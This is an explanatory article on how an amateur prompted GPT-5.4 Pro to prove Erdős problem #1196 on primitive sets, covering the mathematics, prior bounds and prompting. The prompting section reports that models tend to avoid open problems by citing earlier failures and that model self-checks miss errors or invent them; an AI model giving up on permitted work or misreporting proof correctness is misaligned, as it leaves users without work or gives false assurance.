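# How an amateur and GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem #1196

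## The problem, the people and the course of events

Erdős problem #1196 is a conjecture in number theory about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The Hungarian mathematicians Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed it in 1966, and it stayed open for sixty years. On 13 April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro, a language model made by OpenAI. After about 80 minutes the model returned a proof. Specialists found the proof correct, and a computer check later confirmed the result. Within three weeks eight people, including Price, had released a paper that rebuilt the argument and used it to settle further questions.

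AI systems had already answered other Erdős questions, some by reworking published techniques, as Castelvecchi reported in the *Nature* feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026). The proof of #1196 attracted more notice because its strategy surprised people who knew the subject well.

### Primitive sets and the Erdős sum

A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is *primitive* if no member divides another. For example, {2, 3, 7, 11} is primitive, but {2, 3, 6} is not, because 2 divides 6. Any set of primes is primitive, since a prime's only divisors are 1 and itself, but some primitive sets, such as {4, 6, 9}, contain no primes.

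Large primitive sets are easy to make. On the University of Oxford's mathematics website, the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman gives the example of all whole numbers with exactly k prime factors, for a fixed k. Repeats count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. A number has more prime factors than any smaller number that divides it, so no number in this set divides another. The whole numbers from 1,000 to 1,999 also form a primitive set, because any larger multiple of one of them is at least 2,000.

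The *Erdős sum* gives each such set a score. Take each member a, multiply it by its natural logarithm, take the reciprocal, and add up the results:

f(A) = Σ 1/(a log a), summed over all members a of A.

For the set {2, 3, 7, 11} this comes to

1/(2 log 2) + 1/(3 log 3) + 1/(7 log 7) + 1/(11 log 11) ≈ 0.7213 + 0.3034 + 0.0734 + 0.0379 ≈ 1.136.

Small members contribute the most. The number 2 accounts for nearly two thirds of this total, while 1,000 adds only about 0.00014 to the total of any set that contains it.

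Without the condition that no member divides another, the score has no upper limit. The sum over all whole numbers from 2 upwards grows without bound, though extremely slowly. Erdős proved that the scores of primitive sets do have an upper limit, and he conjectured that the set of all primes reaches it, with a score of about 1.64. Lichtman proved that conjecture in 2022, to the surprise of his doctoral supervisor, according to Quanta Magazine (2022). The conjecture is #164 in the catalogue of Erdős's problems and is a different statement from #1196.

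### What #1196 asserts

The primes owe their high score to their smallest members; 2 and 3 alone contribute more than 1. Problem #1196 concerns what is left when small numbers are off limits. Suppose that every member of a primitive set is at least x. How large can its Erdős sum be? The conjecture is that, as x grows, the sum can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero. In symbols, if A is a primitive set contained in [x, ∞), then

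f(A) ≤ 1 + o(1) as x → ∞.

No constant smaller than 1 could be right, as the mathematician Terence Tao noted in the blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026). The reason is that the set of numbers with exactly k prime factors has an Erdős sum that tends to 1 as k increases, even though its smallest member, the product of k twos, grows without limit. Other primitive sets of large numbers have much smaller sums. The sum is only about 0.096 for the thousand numbers from 1,000 to 1,999, and roughly 0.14 for the infinitely many primes above 1,000. The difficulty was in showing that no primitive set of large numbers has a sum appreciably above 1. Before April 2026 the best proven limit was about 1.40.

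The expression o(1), read "little-o of one", stands for an error that depends on x and shrinks to zero as x grows. For any margin, such as 0.01, the error stays below that margin once x is large enough. The conjecture therefore implies that there is a number x such that every primitive set whose members are all at least x has a sum under 1.01, and likewise for 1.001 and any other bound above 1. For each bound, the same x must work for all primitive sets, but the notation doesn't specify how large that x must be.

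GPT-5.4 Pro proved something more exact:

f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

The new term, "big-O of one over log x", is an error no larger than some fixed constant times 1/log x. This limits how slowly the error can shrink, though the required rate is still slow. Squaring x doubles its logarithm, so moving from sets that start at a million to sets that start at a trillion halves the permitted excess over 1. The error shrinks to zero as x grows, so the bound proves the conjecture. The conjecture does not imply the bound, because an error can shrink to zero much more slowly than 1/log x does.

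### The Erdős problems and their website

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) spent much of his life travelling from one collaborator to the next and posing problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) puts their number in the thousands. Some have occupied leading mathematicians for decades, while others were passing questions in a paper or lecture that few people ever tried to answer, so being called an "Erdős problem" does not mean a problem is hard.

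The number 1196 comes from the Erdős Problems website, where Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues more than a thousand of Erdős's problems. Each problem has a page with its statement, status, notes on partial results, references, and a discussion thread where users post ideas, corrections and attempted proofs. Users can also mark a problem as difficult or tractable, say they are working on it, or click a button to see a random open problem. The site warns that the comments have not been verified, so an attempted proof in a thread can't be relied on until other people have checked it.

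Bloom has explained that "open" means only that he knows of no paper solving the problem, and solutions have turned up in old papers that he had not seen. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark that tests AI systems on a selection of the open problems, reports that the list still had 652 open entries in August 2026. #1196 was no longer among them. In *Erdős Problem #1196*, Bloom gives its status as "Proved (Lean)" and credits the solution to "GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)".

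### GPT-5.4 Pro and Lean

GPT-5.4 Pro is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write text in response to a request. It was not built for mathematics. In April 2026 it was among OpenAI's newest public models, and anyone with a ChatGPT Pro subscription could use it. The "Pro" version uses more computation on a question than the ordinary one and can take an hour or longer to answer. ChatGPT then shows the answer with a summary of the model's reasoning, but not the full reasoning.

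The model took about 80 minutes to find its proof of #1196 and another 30 to write it up as a paper in LaTeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price used a commercial product, which matters for judging the case because other people could put the same question to the same model, and some did. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but it had used an internal model that outsiders could not try.

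Lean is an open-source programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A person or program writes the statement of a theorem and its proof as code. A small checking program then accepts the proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and results it has already accepted. Readers therefore do not have to trust whoever wrote the proof, which helps considerably when the writer is a language model whose errors can look convincing. A human must still check that the statement in the code is the intended theorem. In the spring of 2026 Lean covered only part of mathematics, and Castelvecchi described #1196 as a rare case in which software could translate and certify the proof automatically.

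### The people

Liam Price had not attended university when he prompted ChatGPT to solve the problem, as Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes it. He gave Erdős problems to the model as a pastime and did not know the history of this one.

Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, sometimes collaborated with Price and was the first person Price sent the proof to. In late 2025, the two had helped start the trend of trying AI on Erdős problems, using a free version of ChatGPT. An AI researcher then gave each of them a Pro subscription. According to The Decoder, by the time of the proof Barreto expected to join OpenAI's AI for Science team.

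Jared Duker Lichtman, a specialist at Stanford University, had proved the related conjecture about the primes in his doctoral work at Oxford. He had worked on #1196 for seven years, according to *Erdos Problem 1196* (2026), an episode of the BBC radio programme More or Less. He received the answer in an unexpected email, according to BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma*.

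Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, closely follows AI results on the Erdős problems and took a leading part in working out what this proof meant. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, keeps the official record of this problem's status.

Reports conflict about where Price comes from. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) introduces him as an amateur mathematician from the US. Castelvecchi, writing eight days earlier, describes him as working from his home in southwest England. He very probably lives in England, since Castelvecchi's account is more specific and comes from a feature that also describes how Price and Barreto work. Neither article gives his citizenship.

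### Timeline

All the dates below fall in 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 13 April | Price enters the problem into ChatGPT in the afternoon. GPT-5.4 Pro returns a proof after about 80 minutes. |
| About 13–16 April | Price posts the proof in the problem's thread on the Erdős Problems website. Barreto alerts specialists. |
| The following days | Tao comments in the thread that the proof exposes a link, not previously described, between the factor structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes. Work on a Lean version begins. |
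| 17 April | A user of the website questions a language model about the record of the original run, looking for the source of the main idea. |
| 24 April | Scientific American publishes its article, with comments from Price, Lichtman and Tao. |
| By 4 May | A Lean proof of #1196 exists. Barreto obtained it with software from Math, Inc., a Californian start-up. |
| 1 May | Boris Alexeev, Barreto, Yanyang Li, Lichtman, Price, Jibran Iqbal Shah, Quanyu Tang and Tao release their paper, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*. |
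| 4 May | Tao presents the paper on his blog and describes it as a work in progress. |
| 12 May | Bloom's page on the problem receives the last edit in the copy saved on 1 June. It carries the label "Proved (Lean)" and a reference to the paper. |

Two of these entries rest on inference. Scientific American placed Price's post "just over a week" before its own article, which suggests mid-April but not the exact day. The Decoder reported in its first account that work on the Lean proof was still under way, and Tao wrote on 4 May that two of the paper's six main theorems, #1196 and the older conjecture about the primes, already had Lean versions.

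Tao explains the uneven pace by separating three stages in solving a mathematical problem: generating a proof, verifying it, and digesting it, which means turning a correct argument into a coherent explanation that connects with earlier and future work. AI tools made the first two stages extremely fast here. The third still took expert human attention, and the paper of 1 May did not complete it. That version came out early because of public interest, with plans to explore more applications and formalize more of the theorems in Lean before submission to a journal.

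On 21 May, Castelvecchi still cited the paper as a preprint, a manuscript circulated before journal review. No journal appears to have published it by early December 2026.

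## What was known about the problem before April 2026

GPT-5.4 Pro's proof replaced a limit of about 1.40, which came from a 2022 refinement of an argument that Erdős published in 1935. Most of the work between those years took the same approach.

### The date of the conjecture

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* dates the conjecture in #1196 to 1966, which is where the figure of sixty years comes from, but it cites a text printed in 1970 for the statement. The mix-up probably arose because Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi gave two different papers the same title.

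The earlier paper, *On divisibility properties of sequences of integers* (Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi, 1966), is a five-page note about divisibility chains, sequences in which each number divides the next. It does not contain #1196. Its open question, listed as #1217 on Bloom's website, is roughly whether a set that is dense when each member a has weight 1/(a log a) must contain a correspondingly long divisibility chain. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi proved a version with a worse constant but could neither prove nor disprove the sharp one.

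#1196 appears in the later paper, Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi, *On divisibility properties of sequences of integers*, a survey for a number theory colloquium held in Debrecen in 1968. The three wanted it as a stepping stone, since the sharp result on chains would probably follow. The connection is simple. A set with no divisibility chain longer than h splits into at most h primitive sets. If each of those has a sum of at most about 1, the whole set has a sum of at most about h, so a set of large numbers with a large sum must contain a long chain.

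The reviewing service Zentralblatt MATH dates the colloquium to 1968 and the printed volume to 1970. *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture* (Lichtman, 2023) also dates the conjecture to 1968. These dates suggest the problem had been open for about 58 years by April 2026.

### Why the target is 1

No bound below 1 could hold, because of the sets of numbers with exactly k prime factors. Numerical integration gives these Erdős sums for small k:

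| Prime factors, k | Smallest member | Erdős sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the primes) | 2 | 1.637 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.145 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.031 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.989 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.989 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.991 |

The sums fall at first, and in 2013 William Banks and Greg Martin predicted that they would keep falling as k increases. In a 2020 article for the University of Oxford's mathematics website, Lichtman reported a proof that the sum for k = 6 is lower than every other, which contradicts the prediction. The proven upper bound on the distance between the k-th sum and 1 was then slightly larger than 1/√k, but in numerical calculations the distance appeared to be far smaller.

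Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong (2023), in *On Erdős sums of almost primes*, found the true rate. For large k the sum is

1 − (0.0656… + o(1)) × k²/2^k,

where o(1) here shrinks to zero as k grows. The sums therefore approach 1 from below, and almost exponentially fast. The formula is a guide only for large k: at k = 7 its main term puts the shortfall at 0.025, while the actual figure is 0.009.

Their proof also explains where the 1 comes from. Since 1/(n log n) equals the integral of n^(−s) over all s from 1 upwards, the Erdős sum of a set is the integral of the simpler sum Σ n^(−s). For numbers with k prime factors and s just above 1, that simpler sum behaves like a combination of terms of the form

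(log 1/(s − 1))^j / j!, for j = 0, 1, …, k.

Each of these terms integrates to exactly 1 from s = 1 to s = 2. The coefficients in the combination add up to 1 in the limit, so the Erdős sum also tends to 1.

### Erdős's argument of 1935

Primitive sets entered number theory as a tool for studying abundant numbers, which are smaller than the sum of their proper divisors. Harold Davenport had proved that abundant numbers make up a definite proportion of all whole numbers. Erdős found an elementary proof of this that used a primitive set, and mathematicians then began to study such sets for their own sake.

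Counting the members of a primitive set is a poor way to measure its size. Abram Besicovitch showed in 1934 that a primitive set can contain nearly half of the whole numbers up to x for some arbitrarily large values of x. Felix Behrend and Erdős showed in 1935 that the share must come arbitrarily close to zero for other values of x. The Erdős sum is a much better measure because a single upper limit holds for every primitive set. The proof below follows Lichtman's modern version.

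Each member a of the set has an associated class of multiples, which consists of all numbers ab where every prime factor of b is at least P(a), the largest prime factor of a. The class includes a itself, since b can be 1. For a = 6, the largest prime factor is 3, so b can be any odd number and the class is 6, 18, 30, 42 and so on.

The classes of two different members never overlap. For example, the prime factors of 90 in increasing order are 2, 3, 3 and 5. If 90 belongs to the class of a, then a must be the product of the first few primes on this list, so a is 2, 6, 18 or 90. Each of these divides the next, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them, and 90 lies in at most one class. The same reasoning works for any number.

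The *density* of a class is the share of all whole numbers that it contains. The multiples of a have density 1/a. Requiring b to have no prime factor below P(a) multiplies this density by 1 − 1/p for every prime p < P(a). The class of 6 therefore has density 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. Because the classes do not overlap, their densities add up to at most 1.

The last step connects densities with the Erdős sum. A theorem of Franz Mertens gives the product of 1 − 1/p over all primes below y as approximately e^(−γ)/log y, where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The class of a thus has density of about e^(−γ)/(a log P(a)). Since P(a) is never larger than a,

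1/(a log a) ≤ 1/(a log P(a)) ≈ e^γ × (density of the class of a).

Summing this over all members gives an Erdős sum of at most about e^γ ≈ 1.781. Lichtman shows that for composite a, the left-hand side is always smaller than the right-hand side, without approximation. Primes need separate treatment, but those above a large x contribute very little to the sum.

According to *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, the bound e^γ + o(1) for sets of large numbers was already implicit in Erdős's 1935 paper. The later paper recasts his argument as a "Mertens chain", which divides a number by its largest prime factor at each step (90, 18, 6, 2, 1).

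### The bounds from 1935 to 2022

For the next eight decades, mathematicians worked mainly on the other question, which primitive set has the largest sum. Small numbers matter most for that question, and the approximation from Mertens's theorem is least accurate for small primes. Erdős and Zhenxiang Zhang first derived an explicit upper bound of 2.886 from the 1935 argument, and Guy Robin lowered it to 2.77. Erdős and Zhang then lowered it to 1.84 in *Upper bound of ∑ 1/(a_i log a_i) for primitive sequences* (1993).

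Zhang also proved special cases of the conjecture that the primes have the largest sum. In 1991 he proved it for sets whose members have at most four prime factors each, and in 1993 he showed that the primes have a larger sum than the numbers with exactly k prime factors, for every k above 1.

In 2018, Lichtman and Pomerance lowered the general upper bound to e^γ in *The Erdős conjecture for primitive sets*, published in 2019. They grouped the members of a set by smallest prime factor. A prime p is *Erdős strong* if no primitive set whose members all have p as their smallest prime factor has a larger sum than {p}. If every prime is Erdős strong, the conjecture about the primes follows. They confirmed the property for the first hundred million odd primes with a numerical test that compares 1/log p with the Mertens product. But the test fails for 2 and for infinitely many other primes, so applying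 it to more primes could not have proved the conjecture.

None of this helped with #1196. Small numbers play no part in that problem, and the new general limits were no better than what the 1935 argument already gave for large ones:

| Year | Mathematicians | Limit for any primitive set | Limit for primitive sets of large numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Erdős | some finite number | 1.781 (implicit) |
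| 1993 | Erdős and Zhang | 1.84 | 1.781 |
| 2019 | Lichtman and Pomerance | 1.781 | 1.781 |
| 2022 | Lichtman | 1.6366 (the exact maximum) | 1.399 |

### Lichtman's use of the second largest prime

The 1935 argument uses only part of the assumption that the set is primitive, namely that no member's list of prime factors, in increasing order, begins with another member's complete list. Lichtman called sets with this weaker property *L-primitive*, with L for "lexicographic". The set {3, 6} is not primitive, because 3 divides 6, but it is L-primitive, because the list for 6 begins with 2.

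Lichtman showed that L-primitive sets of large numbers can have sums arbitrarily close to e^γ ≈ 1.781, so the 1935 bound is the best possible for these sets. Any progress on #1196 therefore had to use more of the definition of a primitive set than L-primitivity alone.

Lichtman found a way to improve the old argument by looking at where its estimate is too large. The argument replaces log a with the smaller quantity log P(a). If a is written as P(a)^(1+v), so that v measures how much of the size of a lies outside its largest prime, this replacement overstates the contribution of a by a factor of 1 + v. The estimate is twice the true contribution when a is the square of its largest prime (v = 1), but nearly exact when a is a huge prime times a comparatively tiny number (v close to 0). A set could have a sum near e^γ only if numbers of the latter kind supplied nearly all the density.

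An L-primitive set can contain both a number and some of its multiples, which a primitive set cannot. For example, the class of 202 = 2 × 101 consists of 202 times the numbers with no prime factor below 101. Since 404 and 606 lie outside this class, an L-primitive set may contain all three numbers. A primitive set that contains 202 can't contain 404 or 606, because they are multiples of 202, so their classes go unused.

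Lichtman's key lemma uses this spare room to obtain a bound. It applies to a primitive set of composite numbers in which every member a is smaller than P(a)^(1+v), for a fixed v between 0 and 1. Let Q be the second largest prime factor of a, which equals the largest if that prime is repeated. Each a is assigned its own class and the classes of all products ac, where the prime factors of c lie between Q and Q^(1/√v). Lichtman proved that even these enlarged collections do not overlap. If two of them did, comparing the ordered lists of primes would show that either one member divides another or the largest prime of some member is both smaller and larger than Q^(1/√v), which are both impossible.

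The class of ac is 1/c times as dense as the class of a. By Mertens's theorem, the sum of 1/c over all the permitted multipliers is about 1/√v, so the enlarged collections have about 1/√v times the density of the original classes. Their total density is still at most 1, so the original classes have a total density of at most about √v. With v = 0.01, for instance, members smaller than P(a)^1.01 can account for only about a tenth of the available density.

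What remains is to find the worst case allowed by this restriction. It occurs when the members with exponent up to 1 + v supply a density of exactly √v, for every v up to 1. Dividing each contribution by its factor of 1 + v then gives

∫₀¹ dv / (2√v (1 + v)) = π/4 ≈ 0.785.

This is the saving over the 1935 bound, and e^γ × π/4 ≈ 1.399.

The same saving settled the conjecture about the primes. It applies only to composite members, and 1.399 is well below the primes' total of 1.6366, so replacing primes with composites lowers the sum. Lichtman needed separate estimates for small numbers, and showed that every odd prime is Erdős strong. Whether 2 is Erdős strong remained open until 2026, when the new method resolved the question and gave a shorter proof of the whole theorem.

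### Two ways forward from 1.399

Lichtman's paper pointed to one possible way of reaching 1. Banks and Martin's prediction was part of a broader conjecture, which fails for sets that include even numbers but still looked plausible for sets of odd numbers. Under the revised conjecture, any primitive set of odd numbers with at least k prime factors each has an Erdős sum no larger than that of all the odd numbers with exactly k prime factors. The latter sum tends to 1/2 as k grows.

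The revised conjecture would imply #1196. One can divide a primitive set of large numbers into parts by how many times 2 divides each member. Members with few odd prime factors contribute almost nothing to the sum and can be ignored. The remaining odd members contribute at most about 1/2, those divisible by 2 exactly once at most about 1/4, the next part at most about 1/8, and so on, for a total of at most about 1. But the revised conjecture was also unproved, and it was more general than #1196.

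Lichtman planned to extend the 2022 method. The proof of the key lemma allowed no exponent larger than 1/√v, which the method already used, so a better bound required more information about each member. The 1935 argument used each member's largest prime factor, and Lichtman had added the second largest. In a comment on Bloom's page for the problem, written after GPT-5.4 Pro had found its proof, Lichtman described a long-held idea of repeating this step k times. Each primitive set would produce a nested sequence of L-primitive sets, which together would record the k largest prime factors of every member.

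The obstacle was the final calculation. In the 2022 proof, a single number, v, describes the relevant shape of each member, and one short integral gives the worst case. With k repetitions, the worst case becomes an optimization problem over a k-dimensional integral, because the relative sizes of several primes can vary at once. Lichtman found this too complicated to solve in general. He had also occasionally raised it with Noam Brown at OpenAI, and more recently with Freddie Manners at Google DeepMind, but the results were mixed even for small k.

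## How Price chose the problem and prompted the model

Price had not studied any of this work when he gave #1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro. "I didn't know what the problem was," he told Scientific American. He sometimes gave the model Erdős problems to see what came back, and he tried this one on an idle Monday. His part was to pick a problem, write the prompt, ask a second chat to check the answer, and send it to someone who could tell whether it mattered. He and Kevin Barreto had developed this routine over about four months.

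### How the routine developed

Price and Barreto became friends in the summer of 2025 in a Discord chat community devoted to AI. In December they decided that the newest models might be able to solve some Erdős problems and began submitting the problems in batches, according to Quanta Magazine. They picked open problems at random from Bloom's website and at first used the free version of ChatGPT.

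Picking at random makes sense for newcomers like them, who can't easily tell which problems on Bloom's list are hard and which are merely neglected. An attempt takes one message, so trying many problems is easier than studying each one first. It is not known whether Price also came across #1196 at random.

The first apparent success came early on Christmas morning, when Barreto posted a proof of #333, a question about sums of sets of integers. He believed a language model had solved an open Erdős problem entirely by itself for the first time. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto, who had now made this kind of mistake twice, asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

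By 4 January 2026 the pair had solved #728, a problem about divisibility, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. They had used GPT-5.2 Pro, so they probably received the gift of Pro subscriptions within weeks of their first attempts.

### Checking and passing on the answers

Price asks a chatbot for a solution, then gives it to a fresh chat to check. If the check finds errors, he has the model try again, and he repeats this until it judges the proof correct. A fresh chat does not contain the reasoning behind the first answer, so the model has to assess the proof as written. Price does this by hand. AI companies automate similar cycles with software they call a harness or scaffold, according to Quanta Magazine.

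For #1196 one pass was enough. Price told More or Less that he gave the proof to another copy of the model, which essentially found no errors. This was weak evidence that the proof was correct because, as Castelvecchi points out, language models overlook many mistakes and report some that don't exist. Price says he doesn't understand enough mathematics to verify the solutions he obtains. Accounts of his education differ. Quanta Magazine reports that he studied some mathematics in college and left before finishing, while Castelvecchi writes that he had yet to attend university.

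Barreto therefore had to judge which answers deserved an expert's time. When he read Price's message, he realised this one was special and alerted experts. Without someone to do this, a correct proof can easily go unrecognised. One reader in the Hacker News discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem* reported giving a Pro model the same problem and getting an answer in 20 minutes, but did not know enough mathematics to tell whether it was correct.

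Bloom worries more about the opposite failure. He told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical background now post papers of 100 to 200 pages after asking an AI to find the proof, check it and write it up. No human has read these papers, and Bloom expects none will. Price and Barreto used the same kind of automatic check, but then found mathematicians willing to read the result.

### The prompt

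The chat containing Price's prompt is public. The discussion thread on Bloom's page and the AI disclosure in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* both link to it, and a reader copied the prompt into the thread that pr337h4m started, with a placeholder for the problem statement. The rest of the prompt is four sentences, about 50 words in total. It contains no mathematical hint, does not mention Erdős, and does not reveal that the problem is open. Only the description "number theory and primitive sets" is specific to #1196, so Price could have used the same text for almost any problem on the website.

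The prompt opens with "don't search the internet". In April 2026 a search would probably have turned up Bloom's page, which listed the problem as open, and Lichtman's bound of 1.399. GPT-5.4 Pro might then have treated the problem as out of reach, or tried to extend Lichtman's method and run into the same difficult integrals. One Hacker News reader thought this instruction was the key to the success. Another fairly objected that the model had been trained on text from the internet anyway. Lichtman's proof had been public since 2022, so the training data could have included evidence that the problem was hard.

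Forbidding search also prevents the model from finding out that someone has already solved the problem, which is how Barreto went wrong with #333. The risk of missing an earlier solution was small for #1196 because Lichtman had worked on the problem for years and knew the literature.

Price next presents the task as a test of how well the model can "craft non-trivial, novel and creative proofs". Test questions usually have answers, so the wording implies that a solution exists. He and Barreto wanted to imply this because they had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer. Barreto described their remedy as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". The prompt for #1196 is milder because it conceals that the problem is open but does not present it as easy.

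The evidence for this trick is anecdotal. The pair made their observation with an older model and have not reported how often they compared the two kinds of prompt. However, Howlett reported a similar experience in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (2026), writing that many mathematicians find that language models try to avoid an open problem by pointing to earlier failures.

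In the third sentence, Price asks for a "full unconditional proof or disproof". The word "full" discourages partial progress, such as lowering the bound from 1.399 to 1.3. An unconditional proof does not depend on any unproved conjecture. For #1196, this requirement ruled out assuming the revised Banks–Martin conjecture, which implies the result but was then unproved. A model that assumed it could have given a short, valid argument that left the problem open.

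Price's prompt allowed for a disproof, so it didn't tell the model which answer to expect. This may have slowed the model down, since Tao noticed in the reasoning summary that it searched for counterexamples at one point. But asking only for a proof would be a poor choice for a list of conjectures, some of which are false. Mathematicians had generally believed the unit distance conjecture, for example, before it turned out to be false.

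The prompt ends with a reminder, introduced by "REMEMBER" in capitals, that the argument "may require non-trivial, creative and novel elements". This largely repeats the prompt's second sentence. Price may have wanted to steer the model away from standard approaches. GPT-5.4 Pro did take a route that specialists had not tried, but it might have done so without the reminder.

To find out whether any of these instructions helped, someone would have to run one model many times on the same problem, with and without that instruction. The known reruns of #1196 weren't designed to make this comparison. The ten that Arb Research later shared with Tao all included a request not to search the internet, so they can't be used to measure its effect.

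The readers in pr337h4m's thread mostly tried different models. GPT-5.5 Pro took 17 minutes to return an argument for the same bound that GPT-5.4 Pro had proved. Another reader used Price's prompt on the free plan and did not get close to a solution. A third used it with a Pro model, which answered immediately with no visible thinking. That reader wondered whether ChatGPT had silently switched to a different model. Single runs are weak evidence, but these suggest that the prompt's wording was not enough without a strong model.

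People study and copy prompts that produced a famous proof, but failed attempts with the same prompts are less likely to become public. Price may have sent the same four sentences with many problems that remained unsolved, which would make the prompt look much less impressive.

### One prompt and 80 minutes

ChatGPT recorded 80 minutes and 17 seconds of thinking before it gave the proof. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* describes this as an "autonomous run", meaning nobody guided the model. The Decoder reported that the LaTeX write-up took another half hour, which brings the total to just under two hours. The often-repeated "single prompt" refers to finding the proof, and Price used at least one more to have a second chat check it.

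Other problems had taken Price much more work. In the discussion thread for #1196, he contrasted it with #851, which had needed over 20 continuations (further messages asking the model to keep working) and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of reasoning. That is roughly 11 to 15 times as much reasoning as #1196 took. In the same post, he still called the proof of #1196 a "supposed" solution.

Each follow-up message gives a person a chance to steer the model, if only by saying that an argument has failed or that one approach looks better than another. A reader would need to see all of those messages to judge how much of a solution came from the model. For #1196, there is one short prompt, and it contains no mathematical guidance.

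Even with the new method, at least one related problem was harder to solve than #1196. Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 Pro and ideas from the proof of #1196 to solve #858, which concerns sets that satisfy a weaker condition than being primitive. In the comments on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #858*, Chojecki said that one prompt had not been enough and called the first write-up a "messy result of back-and-forth" with several instances of the model. Another user's automated check then found a few minor issues, and Chojecki followed up with a shorter version. By contrast, an autonomous run similar to Price's proved #1217, the 1966 conjecture about divisibility chains.

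### Failed attempts and cost

The accounts of Price's work don't include how many problems he had tried without success, how many attempts he made at each, or how many hours the model ran in total. The 80 minutes that one successful run took therefore can't be used to estimate how long a comparable result would usually take. Tao raised the same concern about Erdős problems in general, where people have run thousands of instances and reported mostly the successes.

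Price's ChatGPT Pro subscription was a gift. The plan cost $100 or $200 a month at the time, according to a reader in pr337h4m's thread. Because the fee was flat, trying another problem cost no extra money. The fee is a poor guide to what OpenAI spent on the computation, because subscribers differ greatly in how much they use.

In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its most capable agent had solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, at a "per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars", as Quanta Magazine reports. If that is the cost of each attempt, each solution cost about 39 times as much, or nearly $12,000 at $300 per attempt.

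If GPT-5.4 Pro also solved one problem in 39, and each attempt took 80 minutes as Price's did, it would use about 52 hours of thinking time per solution. Price's actual success rate could be much higher or lower, since he used a different system and may have chosen different problems.

### The prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture

Three months after Price's run, OpenAI released the prompt behind another proof. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The conjecture states that if a graph has no line whose removal would disconnect part of it, then it has a collection of cycles, or closed loops, that together use each line exactly twice. The proof shows that eight cycles are always enough.

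Howlett's account of the prompt shows that OpenAI dealt with some of the same difficulties as Price, but with much more explicit instructions:

| | Price's prompt for #1196 | OpenAI's prompt for cycle double covers |
|---|---|---|
| Date of proof | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Model | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Treatment of the open status | Presents the problem as a test | Tells the model not to dismiss the problem as unsolved |
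| Encouragement | A reminder that new ideas may be needed | An instruction to work for at least 8 hours before giving up |
| Division of work | One chat | Up to 64 agents in parallel |

Price concealed that #1196 was open, whereas OpenAI raised the issue and told the model not to be put off by it. Both approaches are based on the assumption that a model may stop too early when a problem appears to be unsolved. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Howlett that most of OpenAI's prompt was meant to make the model put in the necessary effort.

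The 64 agents could also do part of the checking during the run, because having several AIs communicate with one another is a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references. Price's chat had no such setup, and he checked the proof afterwards. OpenAI's prompt also allowed far more computation. If all 64 agents had worked for the full eight hours, they would have used 512 agent-hours, whereas the proof of #1196 took less than an hour and a half.

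Sutherland's explanation for such successes gives some support to both prompts. Once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students may spend less time on it, and an easy solution can go unnoticed. The proof for cycle double covers was short and mostly combined methods that people had already tried. A language model can pick up a problem's reputation from papers in its training data. If this makes it give up early, hiding the reputation or telling the model to ignore it could help. But OpenAI's success doesn't show that either, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have found the proof with a plain request.

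## How the proof works

The proof follows random paths from large numbers down through their divisors to 1. A primitive set contains at most one number from each path, which limits how large its Erdős sum can be. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, a May 2026 paper, gives a tidied version that takes about a page plus two lemmas. It uses one identity about divisors, a classical estimate for sums over primes, and some calculus.

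### A random chain meets a primitive set at most once

A divisibility chain, read downwards, is a sequence such as 12, 4, 2, 1. A primitive set can contain at most one number from a chain, because the smaller of any two numbers in the chain divides the larger.

Suppose that a random procedure produces the chain, and let h(n) be the probability that the chain contains n. Adding up h(a) over a primitive set A gives the average number of members of A in the chain. That number is always 0 or 1, so its average is at most 1:

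Σ h(a) ≤ 1, summed over all members a of A.

If the chain hits every number n with probability at least w(n), then the sum of w(a) over A is also at most 1. The chain's construction does not depend on A, so one well-chosen chain gives a bound for every primitive set.

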